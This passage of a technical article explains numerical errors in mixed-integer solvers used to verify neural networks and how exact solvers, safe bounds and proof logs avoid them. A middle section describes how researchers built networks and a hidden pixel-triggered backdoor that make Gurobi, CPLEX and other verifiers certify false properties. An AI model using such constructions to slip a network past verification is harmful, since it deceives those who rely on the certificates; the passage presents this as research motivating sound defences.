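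Cutting planes, the extra inequalities that a solver derives during the search to tighten the relaxation, carry a similar risk. Rounding may shift a cut slightly so that it removes a genuine counterexample. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) calls a method of generating cuts safe if it guarantees that every solution of the original program satisfies every cut in exact arithmetic.

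*Integrality.* The trickle flows described above occur when the solver closes a part of the tree at a solution whose values are only nearly whole numbers. Reducing the integrality tolerance limits them, but according to Gurobi's documentation, this often has significant drawbacks and limited success.

### How often branch and bound goes wrong

Solvers sometimes give wrong results even when all the coefficients and solution values are small whole numbers, as Neumaier and Shcherbina (2002) point out in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* includes their example, a program with a single feasible point far from the solution of its LP relaxation. Many solvers failed on it, mostly when the upper bounds on the variables were large.

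*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) examines how common such failures are by checking a solver's individual decisions as well as its final answers. Hoen and Gleixner ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver, recorded every leaf (a part of the tree that SCIP closed without splitting it further), and tested in exact arithmetic whether closing it was correct.

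The test problems came from two existing collections: 57 that are easy for floating-point SCIP, and 50 that are numerically difficult because their coefficients vary widely in size or their equations are ill-conditioned. Each problem was run twice, the second time with its variables and constraints reordered. The time limit was three hours for solving and checking together.

Fifty-five of the 57 easy problems showed no wrong decisions, although six of these runs reached the time limit. In one of the other two problems, 39 of 688,018 leaves were wrong, but the final answer was correct. In the other, one wrong leaf out of 29 led to an answer off by about 10⁻⁸.

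Results were much worse on the difficult problems. In the original order, 31 of the 50 runs finished in time, and Hoen and Gleixner counted 20 of these as failures. The table shows how many problems each kind of error affected among the runs that finished. Some problems appear in more than one row.

| Error | What SCIP did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solution error | Accepted a point whose whole-number values do not extend to any exact solution | 12 |
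| Bound error | Discarded a part whose exact LP minimum was below the best value found so far | 6 |
| Gap error | Closed a part after finding a solution there, although the exact version of that solution was worse than the part's dual bound | 3 |
| Infeasibility error | Declared an LP relaxation infeasible although it has an exact solution | 2 |

The infeasibility errors matter most for certification. On a problem called aim-200, SCIP wrongly declared one of 7,414 leaves infeasible and so reported the whole problem as infeasible, although it has an exact optimum of 200. With the variables and constraints reordered, SCIP made one such error among 9,534 leaves and again reported infeasibility. If aim-200 had described the counterexamples to a network property, both runs would have falsely certified that property.

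The solution errors were more common and sometimes very large. On one problem, SCIP returned a minimum of 83, but the exact minimum is above 1.2 million. Hoen and Gleixner consider such errors especially troubling when a problem has no exact solution, because the solver may then find a slightly invalid one. In verification, that invalid solution would be a false counterexample to a true property.

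Tightening SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ greatly reduced the number of solution errors. It also made the search trees much larger, which increased solving time and created more numerically difficult leaves. On at least two problems, SCIP still returned slightly invalid solutions.

Errors affected about one leaf in 500,000 on the easy problems and one in 18,000 on the difficult ones, but a certificate needs every leaf to be right, as aim-200 shows. A fast floating-point check, designed to be safe against rounding, could confirm about 94% of the leaf decisions on the easy problems and more than 99% on the difficult ones. The check works best when every variable has finite bounds, which is always the case in a big-M encoding of a network.

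These rates come from general optimisation problems and a simplified version of SCIP, so they may not carry over to neural networks or to commercial solvers that use presolve and cutting planes. Nobody designed those problems to cause failures, but certification may have to deal with a supplier who wants an unsafe network to pass.

### A network built to mislead the solver

Zombori and colleagues built such a network in work presented at a machine-learning conference in 2021. Its simplest version has one input x between 0 and 1 and uses three neurons in sequence:

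- A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- B = ReLU(1 + σA), where σ is below −2
- C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), where ω is a very large number such as 2⁵⁴

The network gives one label when C is 1 and another when C is 0, and the label changes at x = 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, then A = 0 and B = 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1. If x is even slightly larger, B falls below 1, the huge weight makes the input of C negative, and C = 0.

The computed value of C depends on the order of the additions. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴. Subtracting ω first and then adding 1 gives the correct value of 1, but adding 1 first and then subtracting ω gives 0. The network's supplier can make the running program add the 1 last, but no one but its developers controls the order inside a commercial solver, where presolve and other proprietary steps rearrange the constraints. A solver that adds the 1 first computes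 C = 0 everywhere and reports that the label never changes.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether the label at x = 0.75 holds over the entire input range. It does not, since every x up to 0.5 has the other label. They tried 500 random values of σ with each of 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, and ran MIPVerify with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. All three reported infeasibility for all 8,500 combinations, thereby certifying a false property.

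A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 additional layers. The product of the weights is still ω, but the typical weight is only about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2 with 50. For every ω above 2⁵⁴, all three solvers again failed every time. At exactly 2⁵⁴, between 92% and 99% of the networks caused all three to fail, depending on σ and the number of layers. Checking the weights for extreme values is therefore not enough to prevent these failures. Gurobi's manual has a similar warning for optimisation models in general. Replacing one coefficient of 10⁶ with a chain of six coefficients of 10 makes the matrix look better, but the tolerances along the chain can still add up to an error of 1.

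The attack also works inside a useful network. Zombori and colleagues added their construction to the digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported adversarial examples on 4.38% of the test images. It acts as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network replaces its predicted digit with the next one. That pixel is black in every image of the data set, so the backdoor has no effect on ordinary tests.

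At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can always brighten the pixel enough to trigger the backdoor, so 100% of the images have adversarial examples. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same figure it would give if the backdoor did not exist.

The solver's arithmetic causes the error here. The backdoor is present and behaves the same way in both the real-arithmetic network and the deployed network, so an exact solver should detect it if the encoding is correct and its limits are valid.

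Searching for counterexamples without a solver is a useful extra check but not a reliable one. Two standard attack algorithms found adversarial examples in the backdoored network, one on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. When Zombori and colleagues changed the trigger from one pixel to a nine-pixel pattern, both algorithms missed the backdoor completely.

They also ran what they describe as preliminary tests on several other verifiers. Neurify, which relies on linear programs, declared all 1,000 images safe on the backdoored classifier, possibly because of a bug. Nnenum, a geometric method, wrongly certified 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with a mixed integer program, wrongly certified 33 of 980. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, detected the problem in the small network, the only one it could process.

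### Perturbing the weights as a defence

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed multiplying each weight by a random factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε before verification, with ε as small as 10⁻⁹. This barely affects ordinary networks. The original digit classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and MIPVerify returned the same verdict for every test image.

The attack depends on two huge weights that cancel exactly. After the perturbation, they differ by an amount on the order of εω, or about 2 × 10⁷ for ε = 10⁻⁹ and ω = 2⁵⁴. The 1 that the solver used to lose is negligible by comparison. If the difference is negative, C is always 0 and the backdoor stays off. If it is positive, the backdoor still works, but C is large enough for the solver to detect. Each outcome has a probability of about one half.

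On the small networks, Gurobi gave the right verdict whenever the original behaviour had survived the perturbation. On the backdoored classifier, it revealed the backdoor for only 75.85% of the test images with ε = 10⁻³, 91.03% with 10⁻⁶ and 98.3% with 10⁻⁹, which still left 1.7% of the images with a false certificate.

The verifier also approves the network if a perturbation happens to switch the backdoor off. That approval is valid only for the perturbed network, so either the supplier has to deploy the perturbed version or the verifier has to repeat the test with new random perturbations.

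The defence targets one attack and does not make the solver sound. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible. They also considered running the verifier at higher precision than the network, but concluded that an attacker could then design a network whose own rounding triggers the bad behaviour, which the more precise verifier would miss.

### Images that exploit the network's own rounding

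At about the same time, Jia and Rinard studied an attacker who can choose the images but cannot change the network. They trained two small convolutional networks to be robust, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR10). MIPVerify, running on Gurobi, could prove robustness for 94.63% of the digits at a radius of 0.1 and for 44.73% of the photographs at a radius of 2/255.

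The attack takes an image that MIPVerify has certified and proceeds in three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. The aim is that darkening it by a further factor of about 10⁻⁷ would change the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the permitted region where the margin is smallest. It will be positive, but very close to zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that point, keeping those that lower the margin, until the running network gives a different label.

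The third step works because rounding makes the running network's output jump around as the input changes slightly. These jumps are much larger than the change in the input would explain, and they differ between implementations.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 certified images from each data set on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. The most vulnerable implementation used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the alternatives but rounds less accurately. The attack succeeded against it on 7 of the 32 digits and 25 of the 32 photographs. Many attacks failed because the solver became extremely slow near the boundary and ran out of time before finding a small enough margin.

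The margins in this attack can be smaller than Gurobi's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so some of the verifier's certificates may have been false even for the real-arithmetic network. But solver error cannot explain why the number of successful attacks ranged from 6 to 25 across implementations, because the photographs and verdicts were the same and only the network's arithmetic changed. Exact solving would therefore not prevent the attack. Random changes to the weights would not prevent it either, because the attacker could repeat the search on the changed network.

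Jia and Rinard warn that verifying slightly more than necessary, for example by proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim is correct. In their hardest successful attack, the running network had a margin of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ before the random search began, which is thousands of times the rounding error of a single operation. Attackers who can also choose the weights can make the discrepancy as large as they like by rescaling the scores.

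Looser verifiers leave some room for rounding error as a side effect. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that propagates linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to make CROWN give a wrong verdict. In real arithmetic, one of its neurons reaches the activation threshold but never crosses it, and the network's competing score is only 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but rounding changed the label on all five implementations.

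Both sets of experiments used software from around 2020, and current releases may order their operations differently. But Gurobi's documented default tolerances are still large compared with the margins in Jia and Rinard's attack. Later work has focused more on how networks actually run. Examples include *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), on the verification of deployed networks, and Murray's counterexamples, mentioned earlier.

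## How an exact solver avoids rounding error

The simplest way to avoid these errors would be to run branch and bound entirely in fractions, solving the linear program at every node exactly, but this is slow. Cook, Koch and colleagues (2013), in *A hybrid branch-and-bound approach for exact rational mixed-integer programming*, cite tests in which the exact solver QSopt_ex was on average only two to five times slower than ordinary solvers on a single linear program. A branch-and-bound search that called QSopt_ex at every node slowed down much more.

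Setting one binary variable changes a linear program only slightly, so a floating-point solver can start from the parent node's solution and usually needs only a few more simplex steps. An exact solver can start from the same solution, but it must compute the new one in fractions by solving a large system of linear equations exactly at every node. Most of that precision is unnecessary, because to discard a part of the tree, the solver only has to establish that the dual bound is on the right side of a threshold.

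The opposite approach keeps everything in floating point and controls the direction of rounding. This is fast, but it cannot exactly store a coefficient such as 37/255 or a solution such as x = 1/3, and it cannot resolve some numerically difficult nodes. Cook and colleagues combined the two approaches.

One of their motivating applications closely resembles network verification. It consists of 98 programs that describe possible faults in small arithmetic circuits, and proving a program infeasible certifies the circuit. For one program, alu10_7, the solvers SCIP and CPLEX returned optimal values of 83, 84 and 91 under different settings, although the program has no solution.

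### Floating point proposes, exact arithmetic confirms

The hybrid solver stores the problem twice, once in fractions and once in floating point, and uses both copies in a single search tree. At each node it proceeds as follows:

1. A floating-point LP solver solves the relaxation approximately.
2. If that solver reports infeasibility, the hybrid solver looks for a proof that holds in exact arithmetic. If it finds none, it solves the relaxation in fractions.
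3. If the LP solver reports a solution, the hybrid solver computes a safe bound from it. It discards the node if this bound is no better than the best solution found so far, comparing the two without any tolerance.
4. If the variables that must be whole numbers are close to whole numbers, the hybrid solver solves the relaxation exactly and tests the exact solution. It stores any solution that passes in fractions and closes the node.
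5. Otherwise it branches.

These checks cover all four kinds of error that Hoen and Gleixner found in floating-point SCIP. On aim-200, for example, step 2 would have caught the leaf that SCIP wrongly declared infeasible.

The choice of branching variable needs no check, because a poor choice only slows the search. SCIP 10 therefore still uses floating-point trial solves to choose the variable, but it does not use their bounds to fix variables. It also branches when every binary variable is within the tolerance of 0 or 1 but some are not exactly 0 or 1. An exact solution therefore cannot contain a value such as a = 10⁻⁶, which causes trickle flow in an ordinary solver.

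### A safe bound from approximate multipliers

The method depends on getting a valid bound from an approximate LP solution with little computation. The exact certificate described earlier, for maximising cᵀv subject to Av ≤ β, is a vector of multipliers p ≥ 0 with pᵀA = cᵀ, which proves that cᵀv ≤ pᵀβ. A floating-point LP solver returns multipliers along with its solution, but they usually satisfy pᵀA = cᵀ only approximately. Neumaier and Shcherbina showed how to allow for the discrepancy in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*.

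Let p̃ be the returned multipliers, with any negative ones set to zero, and let r = c − Aᵀp̃ be the residual, the amount by which the equation fails. For every v that satisfies the constraints,

cᵀv = p̃ᵀAv + rᵀv ≤ p̃ᵀβ + rᵀv.

Only rᵀv is unknown, and it is small if the multipliers are nearly right. If each variable vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then rᵢvᵢ is at most rᵢuᵢ when rᵢ is positive and at most rᵢlᵢ when rᵢ is negative. This gives the safe bound

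cᵀv ≤ p̃ᵀβ + Σ(rᵢ > 0) rᵢuᵢ + Σ(rᵢ < 0) rᵢlᵢ.

Any non-negative numbers p̃ give a valid bound, so even a bug in the LP solver cannot make the result false, though bad numbers give a useless bound. The formula contains only additions and multiplications, so the computer can evaluate it in floating point with directed rounding. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each rᵢ, because calculating the residual also involves rounding, and then rounds the final sum up.

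The two-neuron network shows the effect. The exact proof that z₁ − z₂ is at most 3/8 gave a multiplier of 1/2 to each of four inequalities: z₁ ≤ a₁, z₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ x + 1/4. Suppose that the LP solver returns 0.499 for the last one. Adding the inequalities with these multipliers gives

z₁ − 0.999z₂ ≤ 0.37525 + 0.001x.

Subtracting 0.001z₂ from both sides leaves z₁ − z₂ on the left and a residual of 0.001x − 0.001z₂ on the right. Since x is at most 1 and z₂ is at least 0, the residual is at most 0.001 and the safe bound is 0.37625. This bound is valid but slightly weaker than 3/8 = 0.375.

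An error in the other direction shows why the correction is necessary. With 0.501 in place of 1/2, the same calculation gives

z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.37475 − 0.001x + 0.001z₂.

A solver that ignored the residual would report a bound of 0.37475, which is too low because the relaxation attains 0.375. Within the permitted ranges, the residual is largest at x = −1 and z₂ = 5/4, where it equals 0.00225. Adding this to 0.37475 gives a safe bound of 0.377.

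The small loss rarely matters when the exact bound is well below the limit. In the branch with a₁ = 1, the exact bound is −1/4 and the limit is 1/8. If the multiplier on z₂ ≥ x + 1/4 is 0.999 instead of 1, the safe bound is −0.24875, which is still far below 1/8, so the solver can close this node without exact rational arithmetic.

The same idea proves infeasibility. If the program contains the negated claim z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1/8 as a constraint, adding it to the inequalities in this branch gives

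0.001z₂ − 0.001x ≤ −0.37475.

The left side is always at least −0.001, so no point satisfies the constraints. A textbook proof of infeasibility requires the multipliers to cancel the variables exactly. Here they leave a remainder, but it is far too small to remove the contradiction.

### How the correction can fail

In *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, Steffy and Wolter call this method primal bound shift, or bound shift for short, because it shifts the error onto the multipliers of the variables' limits. They show that the correction equals the sum of the residuals, each multiplied by the relevant limit. With 1,000 variables between −10 and 10 and residuals of 10⁻⁹, the correction is at most 10⁻⁵. If the limits were ±1 million, it could reach 1.

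If a variable with a non-zero residual has no limit in the relevant direction, the bound is infinite and therefore useless. Cook and colleagues tested bound shift on 57 problems and got an infinite bound at the root node (the start of the tree) in 16 of them. In 39 of the other 41, the relative difference from the exact LP bound was at most 10⁻⁹.

Every variable in a big-M encoding has finite limits. Tighter limits strengthen the relaxation and also reduce the loss in the safe bound. The limits must be valid, because the formula for the safe bound uses them directly.

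The formula is easy to get wrong in code. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found two errors in the version published by Neumaier and Shcherbina, both caused by an inconsistent sign for the multipliers. Many works had cited the formula without reporting the errors. The team noticed them only when their optimisation software behaved in contradictory ways.

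On one small test problem with an exact minimum of −18,000, the published scheme gave a supposedly safe lower bound of about −3,023, which is wrong because it exceeds the minimum. The corrected scheme gave about −18,963. LP solvers also differ in the sign they give to multipliers, so anyone who implements the bound should test it on problems with known answers. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend using an interval arithmetic library, which handles the rounding directions automatically.

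### Project and shift

Steffy and Wolter developed a method called project and shift for problems in which some variables have no finite limits. It corrects the multipliers so that Aᵀp = c and p ≥ 0 hold exactly.

The slow part of the computation happens once, at the root node. The solver chooses a set S of constraints whose multipliers can correct any residual, and factorises their matrix using exact fractions so that it can later solve equations with that matrix quickly. It also finds a reference vector p* that satisfies both conditions and has a positive multiplier for every constraint in S. Finding p* requires solving one or two linear programs exactly.

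At each later node, the solver does three things:

1. It computes the residual r = c − Aᵀp̃ in fractions.
2. It finds a correction w, using only the constraints in S, such that Aᵀw = r. The vector p̃ + w then satisfies the equation exactly but may contain negative multipliers.
3. It computes (1 − λ)(p̃ + w) + λp*, with the smallest λ between 0 and 1 that leaves no negative multipliers.

The result satisfies the equation because both of its parts do, so it is an exact certificate. The vector p* stays usable throughout the tree because any constraint added later can have a multiplier of zero.

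In the two-neuron example, S can consist of the same four inequalities. When the LP solver returns 0.499 instead of 1/2 for one multiplier, the residual is 0.001 for x and −0.001 for z₂. The correction adds 0.001 to that multiplier, which removes both residuals. No multiplier is negative, so λ = 0 and the bound is exactly 3/8. In larger problems, the repaired multipliers satisfy the conditions but may not give the best possible bound.

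The choice of p* affects the strength of the bound. If one of its multipliers in S is tiny, the solver may need a large λ to remove a small negative value, which moves the bound most of the way towards the one p* gives. Steffy and Wolter therefore tested versions that make the smallest of these multipliers as large as possible. They also found the bounds improved when S contained only the constraints that hold with equality at the root solution.

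Project and shift worked on 57 of the 59 test problems, whereas only 28 had finite limits on every variable. Both project and shift and bound shift can be used for a network with valid big-M limits. Bound shift takes less computation at each node, but project and shift can help when the limits are loose.

On a test problem called bell3a, Cook and colleagues' solver finished after 362,609 nodes with project and shift, but had not finished after 218 million nodes when restricted to bound shift.

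### Solving a linear program exactly

Some nodes still need an exact LP solution. Exact LP solvers also begin in floating point, because they can use the basis that the simplex method finds there. The basis is essentially a list of the constraints that hold with equality and determine the solution, so it contains no rounded numbers. If the list is right, solving the corresponding equations in fractions gives the exact solution, however inaccurate the floating-point values were.

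QSopt_ex takes the basis from a double-precision solver, computes its solution in fractions and tests whether it is feasible and optimal. If the basis fails, QSopt_ex increases the precision, runs more simplex steps and tests again, repeating this until a basis passes. Cook and colleagues report that the first basis is optimal in most cases, so most of the extra time goes into solving and checking the equations.

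SoPlex, the LP solver in the same software suite as SCIP, uses iterative refinement, which Gleixner, Steffy and Wolter published in 2016. It solves the linear program in floating point and computes the remaining errors exactly. It then multiplies those errors by a large factor and solves a new linear program for the correction, again in floating point. Finally, it scales the correction back down and adds it to the first solution, which gives more correct digits. SoPlex can repeat these steps.

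For example, a machine that keeps three digits solves 3x = 1 as x = 0.333, which leaves an error of 1 − 3 × 0.333 = 0.001. The solver multiplies this error by 1,000 and solves 3y = 1, which gives y = 0.333. It then divides y by 1,000 and adds the result to the first answer to get 0.333333. With enough digits, the solver can identify the fraction 1/3 and confirm it by substituting it into the original equation.

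Eifler and Gleixner replaced QSopt_ex with SoPlex in their 2021 revision of the hybrid solver, citing evidence that refinement performs better than gradually raising the precision. SCIP 10 supports both LP solvers and uses SoPlex by default.

According to Hojny and colleagues, SCIP 10 solves a relaxation exactly whenever the cheaper bounds fail. By default it also does so in these situations:

- at the end of the root node
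- at depths 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on in the tree
- when it has to determine whether the problem is unbounded
- when the floating-point solution is close to having whole numbers where the program requires them
- when the floating-point bound is close to the value that would close the node
- when every integer variable has a fixed value.

In a network, the last case means that every neuron's phase is fixed. The network is then linear, and one exact LP settles the question for that combination of phases.

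A solver may need an exact LP when a bound is close to the threshold. For example, if the property is "y is at most 5" and the true maximum is exactly 5, a safe bound of 5.0000001 leaves the node open, and further branching might never close it. Solving the LP exactly can give a bound of 5, which completes the proof.

### Presolve in fractions

Presolve can change the problem before these checks run, so it has to be exact as well. SCIP passes a rational copy of the problem to PaPILO, a presolve library whose code works with any type of number. PaPILO runs its usual routines using fractions, with all tolerances set to zero. These routines include tightening the variables' limits, removing redundant constraints and testing what follows from setting a binary variable to 0 or 1.

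In the earlier example, x + 10⁸y = −1 with x and y at least zero, floating-point presolve could lead to a verdict of feasible or infeasible, depending on which variable it processed first. With zero tolerance, the program is infeasible regardless of the order.

Eifler and Gleixner tested whether stricter comparisons make presolve less effective. On the 57 easy problems that Hoen and Gleixner later reused, rational and floating-point presolve made almost the same number of simplifications. On the 50 numerically difficult problems, rational presolve fixed fewer variables on average (41.4 compared with 53.8) but tightened slightly more limits (55.8 compared with 51.4). Rational presolve takes longer, but PaPILO can spread the work over several processor threads.

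### Safe cutting planes

Many cuts depend on rounding down to a whole number, where a tiny error can have a large effect. If a and b are binary and the constraints imply a + b ≤ 1.5, then a + b ≤ 1 is a valid cut. But suppose the true right-hand side is exactly 1 and floating-point arithmetic returns 0.9999999999999999. Rounding down then gives a + b ≤ 0, which removes every solution in which either variable is 1, and these could include counterexamples to the network property being checked.

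Rounding the right-hand side up during the calculation prevents this. The result may be 1.0000000000000002, but rounding it down to a whole number still gives 1. Cook, Dash, Fukasawa and Goycoolea used this principle in their 2009 method for Gomory mixed-integer cuts, a standard family of cuts made by combining several constraints and then rounding the coefficients. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2023) extends the method to problems with arbitrary fractions.

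The procedure begins by replacing each constraint with a slightly looser one that floating point can represent. Suppose the constraint is x/3 + y ≤ 1, with x at least −1, and the machine stores 1/3 as 0.333. Replacing x/3 with 0.333x changes the left side by −x/3000, which is at most 1/3000 because x ≥ −1. The inequality 0.333x + y ≤ 1 + 1/3000 is therefore valid, and rounding its right side up to 1.000334 keeps it valid. This works as long as every variable involved has at least one finite bound.

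The solver then combines the loosened constraints using approximate multipliers from the LP solution. It rounds each addition and multiplication in the direction that weakens the inequality. It applies the cut formula with the same kind of rounding, so the cut may be slightly weaker than one computed exactly, but it cannot exclude a solution. An exact calculation would first have to solve the relaxation in fractions, which the hybrid design is meant to avoid.

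After creating a cut, SCIP rescales it and limits the length of its coefficients. Long coefficients would lengthen the fractions in every later exact LP, making it harder to solve.

Gomory cuts are the only cuts that SCIP 10 generates in exact mode. Developers can write extensions that add others, but SCIP runs only those marked by their developers as safe for exact solving, and it does not test whether they are. To use the inequalities that Anderson and colleagues derived for individual neurons, a user could write such an extension or add a selection of the inequalities to the mixed integer program as ordinary constraints with exact coefficients.

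### Propagation and learned constraints

Constraint propagation uses the limits on some variables to tighten the limits on others, without solving an LP. If the solver sets a₁ = 0 in the two-neuron network, then z₁ ≤ a₁ and z₁ ≥ 0 give z₁ = 0, and z₁ ≥ x gives x ≤ 0. For each variable, SCIP stores exact limits and floating-point limits that are never tighter than the exact ones, so it can propagate in floating point and round every new limit outwards.

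*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) describes this method and another for learning from closed nodes. When a relaxation is infeasible or its bound closes the node, the solver uses the LP multipliers to combine the constraints into a single inequality that shows why the node can be closed. If the combination leaves out the branching decisions, the inequality holds throughout the tree and can help close other nodes. SCIP computes the inequality with directed rounding, as it does for a cut.

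For example, the branch with a₁ = 1 in the two-neuron network contradicts the negated claim z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1/8. Adding z₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁ to −z₂ ≤ −x − 1/4 gives z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3/4 − a₁, which combines with the negated claim to give a₁ ≤ 5/8. Since a₁ is binary, it must be zero in every counterexample, at every node of the tree. Using the approximate multiplier 0.999 from before weakens the bound to 0.62625, which still forces a₁ to be zero.

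SCIP uses learned inequalities only for propagation and does not add them to the LP relaxation.

### Turning approximate solutions into exact ones

Ordinary solvers use heuristics to find good solutions early. SCIP 10 also runs its standard floating-point heuristics in exact mode, after disabling any steps that would restrict the problem without a safe proof. SCIP checks each solution exactly before accepting it, so an incorrect solution from a heuristic does no harm.

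To save time, SCIP first does this check in floating point and calculates an upper limit on the accumulated rounding error for each constraint. If the constraint holds or fails by more than that limit, the result is certain. Otherwise SCIP repeats the calculation in fractions, which it often has to do for constraints that hold with equality.

Few heuristic solutions would pass such a check unchanged, so SCIP first tries to repair them. It rounds each integer variable to the nearest whole number, fixes it there and solves the remaining linear program exactly. When the problem encodes a neural network, this keeps the combination of phases the heuristic found and looks for an exact input that produces it. Eifler and Gleixner reported success rates of 46.9% on the easy problems and 25.6% on the difficult ones.

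Their 2021 version switched the repair off when more than 80% of the variables were continuous, because the exact LPs could take too long. In verification problems with image inputs, the share can easily be higher. A digit image has 784 pixels, each a continuous variable, while Tjeng and colleagues' classifier had only about 121 unstable neurons per image.

A simpler alternative for a network is to take the input from the approximate solution, move each pixel into its permitted range and evaluate the network in fractions. The input determines all the other variables, so the evaluation shows whether that input is an exact counterexample. It does not help to prove a property, because a proof depends on the bounds in the tree.

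### Running SCIP in exact mode

To use exact mode, SCIP must be built with GMP for rational arithmetic, MPFR for converting fractions to floating-point numbers, the Boost multiprecision library and an exact LP solver such as SoPlex. A typical run in SCIP's interactive shell has these steps:

1. Enter `set exact enable TRUE`.
2. To save a proof log, set `certificate/filename` to the name of the output file.
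3. Read the problem, for example with `read network.lp`.
4. Enter `optimize`, then `display solution` if SCIP has found one.

Exact mode has to be on before SCIP creates the problem, so that SCIP reads the coefficients in the file directly as fractions. Programs that use SCIP as a library can turn it on by calling `SCIPenableExactSolving()`.

Sources spell the parameter differently. Hojny and colleagues write `exact/enabled`, but SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* gives `exact/enable` in both the edition for version 10.0.0 and a copy from May 2026. Users should follow the documentation and check that SCIP accepts the setting.

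SCIP's exact mode reads the MPS, LP, CIP, OPB, WBO and ZIMPL formats. It reads coefficients exactly, whether they are written as whole numbers, fractions or decimals. It treats 0.1 as 1/10, so the exported file must contain the network's weights either as decimals with every digit or as fractions.

A user can confirm that exact mode is on by minimising a binary variable *a* subject to *a* ≥ 10⁻⁷. The exact answer is 1, but a floating-point solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may return 0, because 0 violates the constraint by only 10⁻⁷.

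Exact mode supports only linear constraints and objectives, which is enough for ReLU networks. A network with a sigmoid activation, for example, would first need a sound piecewise linear approximation.

### Commercial solvers and later releases

Hojny and colleagues write that almost all available MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic with tolerances. Gurobi users can choose smaller tolerances and turn on a setting against trickle flow, but the solver still rounds its calculations, so neither option makes it exact.

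An exact solver can still use a commercial product for part of its work. Cook and colleagues used CPLEX to solve the floating-point relaxations, then computed safe bounds from its output, as did Eifler and Gleixner. A verifier that runs its own branch and bound could use Gurobi in the same way, provided the verifier confirms every decision to close a node.

Only a few of the changes in SCIP's updates since version 10.0.0 concern exact mode. Version 10.0.1, which SCIP (2026) released in February, fixed the checking of exact solutions that a user supplies at the start and corrected a measure of how effective a cut is. Version 10.0.2 fixed an installation fault that had left files needed for the exact LP interface out of some builds, according to NewReleases' *github scipopt/scip v10.0.2*. Version 6.0.0 of the PySCIPOpt interface gave Python users access to some of the exact functions, according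 to NewReleases' *github scipopt/PySCIPOpt v6.0.0*.

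## Producing and checking a proof of the verdict

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from a solver's result but does not protect against programming errors. The published formula for the safe bound contained two sign errors, and SCIP 10.0.1 corrected how exact mode checked some solutions. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, note that modern MILP solvers easily contain several hundred thousand lines of code. Hojny and colleagues consider it currently impossible to formally verify that a program as complex as SCIP has no mistakes.

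Many users compare the answers of several solvers instead of checking a proof. Agreement between solvers is weak evidence if the network's supplier is hostile. The three solvers that Zombori and colleagues tested agreed on the wrong verdict for all 8,500 of their simplest networks.

A proof log offers better protection. The solver writes each step of its reasoning to a file as it searches, and a separate program, the checker, tests each one. The checker needs only simple arithmetic with fractions, whereas the solver needs heuristics, LP solvers, cuts and a long search to find the proof. If a bug in the solver leads to a false verdict, at least one step in the log will be wrong and a correct checker will reject it, leaving the user with no proof rather than a false one. Eifler and Gleixner note that such logs are already standard for Boolean satisfiability solvers.

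### Farkas certificates

When branch and bound proves that a program is infeasible, each leaf of the tree is a linear program with no solution. The usual proof for one such program, with constraints Av ≤ b, is a Farkas certificate. This is a vector of multipliers p, one for each constraint, such that

p ≥ 0, pᵀA = 0 and pᵀb < 0.

If some v satisfied the constraints, multiplying them by p and adding them up would give 0 = pᵀAv ≤ pᵀb < 0, which is impossible. Checking a certificate means confirming that no multiplier is negative, every variable cancels, and the resulting right-hand side is below zero. Every infeasible linear program has a Farkas certificate, and if the coefficients are rational, the multipliers can be too.

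The approximate proof given earlier for the branch with a₁ = 1 ended with 0.001z₂ − 0.001x ≤ −0.37475. It is easy to turn this proof into an exact certificate. Adding 0.001 times each of the limits −z₂ ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 cancels the variables and gives 0 ≤ −0.37375.

Gokavarapu proves that an infeasible program with d variables has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of its constraints. The proof for a leaf therefore need not grow when the solver adds cuts, although finding a short certificate may require solving another linear program.

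No equally compact proof is known for mixed integer programs in general. Cheung and colleagues point out that short certificates may not exist, so a log may have to be about as long as the search it records.

### The VIPR format

Cheung and colleagues designed VIPR (Verifying Integer Programming Results), a log format that SCIP's exact mode uses. A VIPR file first lists the problem's variables (VAR), which of them must be whole numbers (INT), the objective (OBJ) and the constraints (CON). It then states the claim, called the relation to prove (RTP), which is either that the problem is infeasible or that its optimal value lies in a given range. Finally, it lists any known solutions (SOL) and the derived inequalities (DER), each with the reason it holds.

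The format flattens the search tree into a single list, so the checker can read it from top to bottom. A line can follow from earlier ones in these ways:

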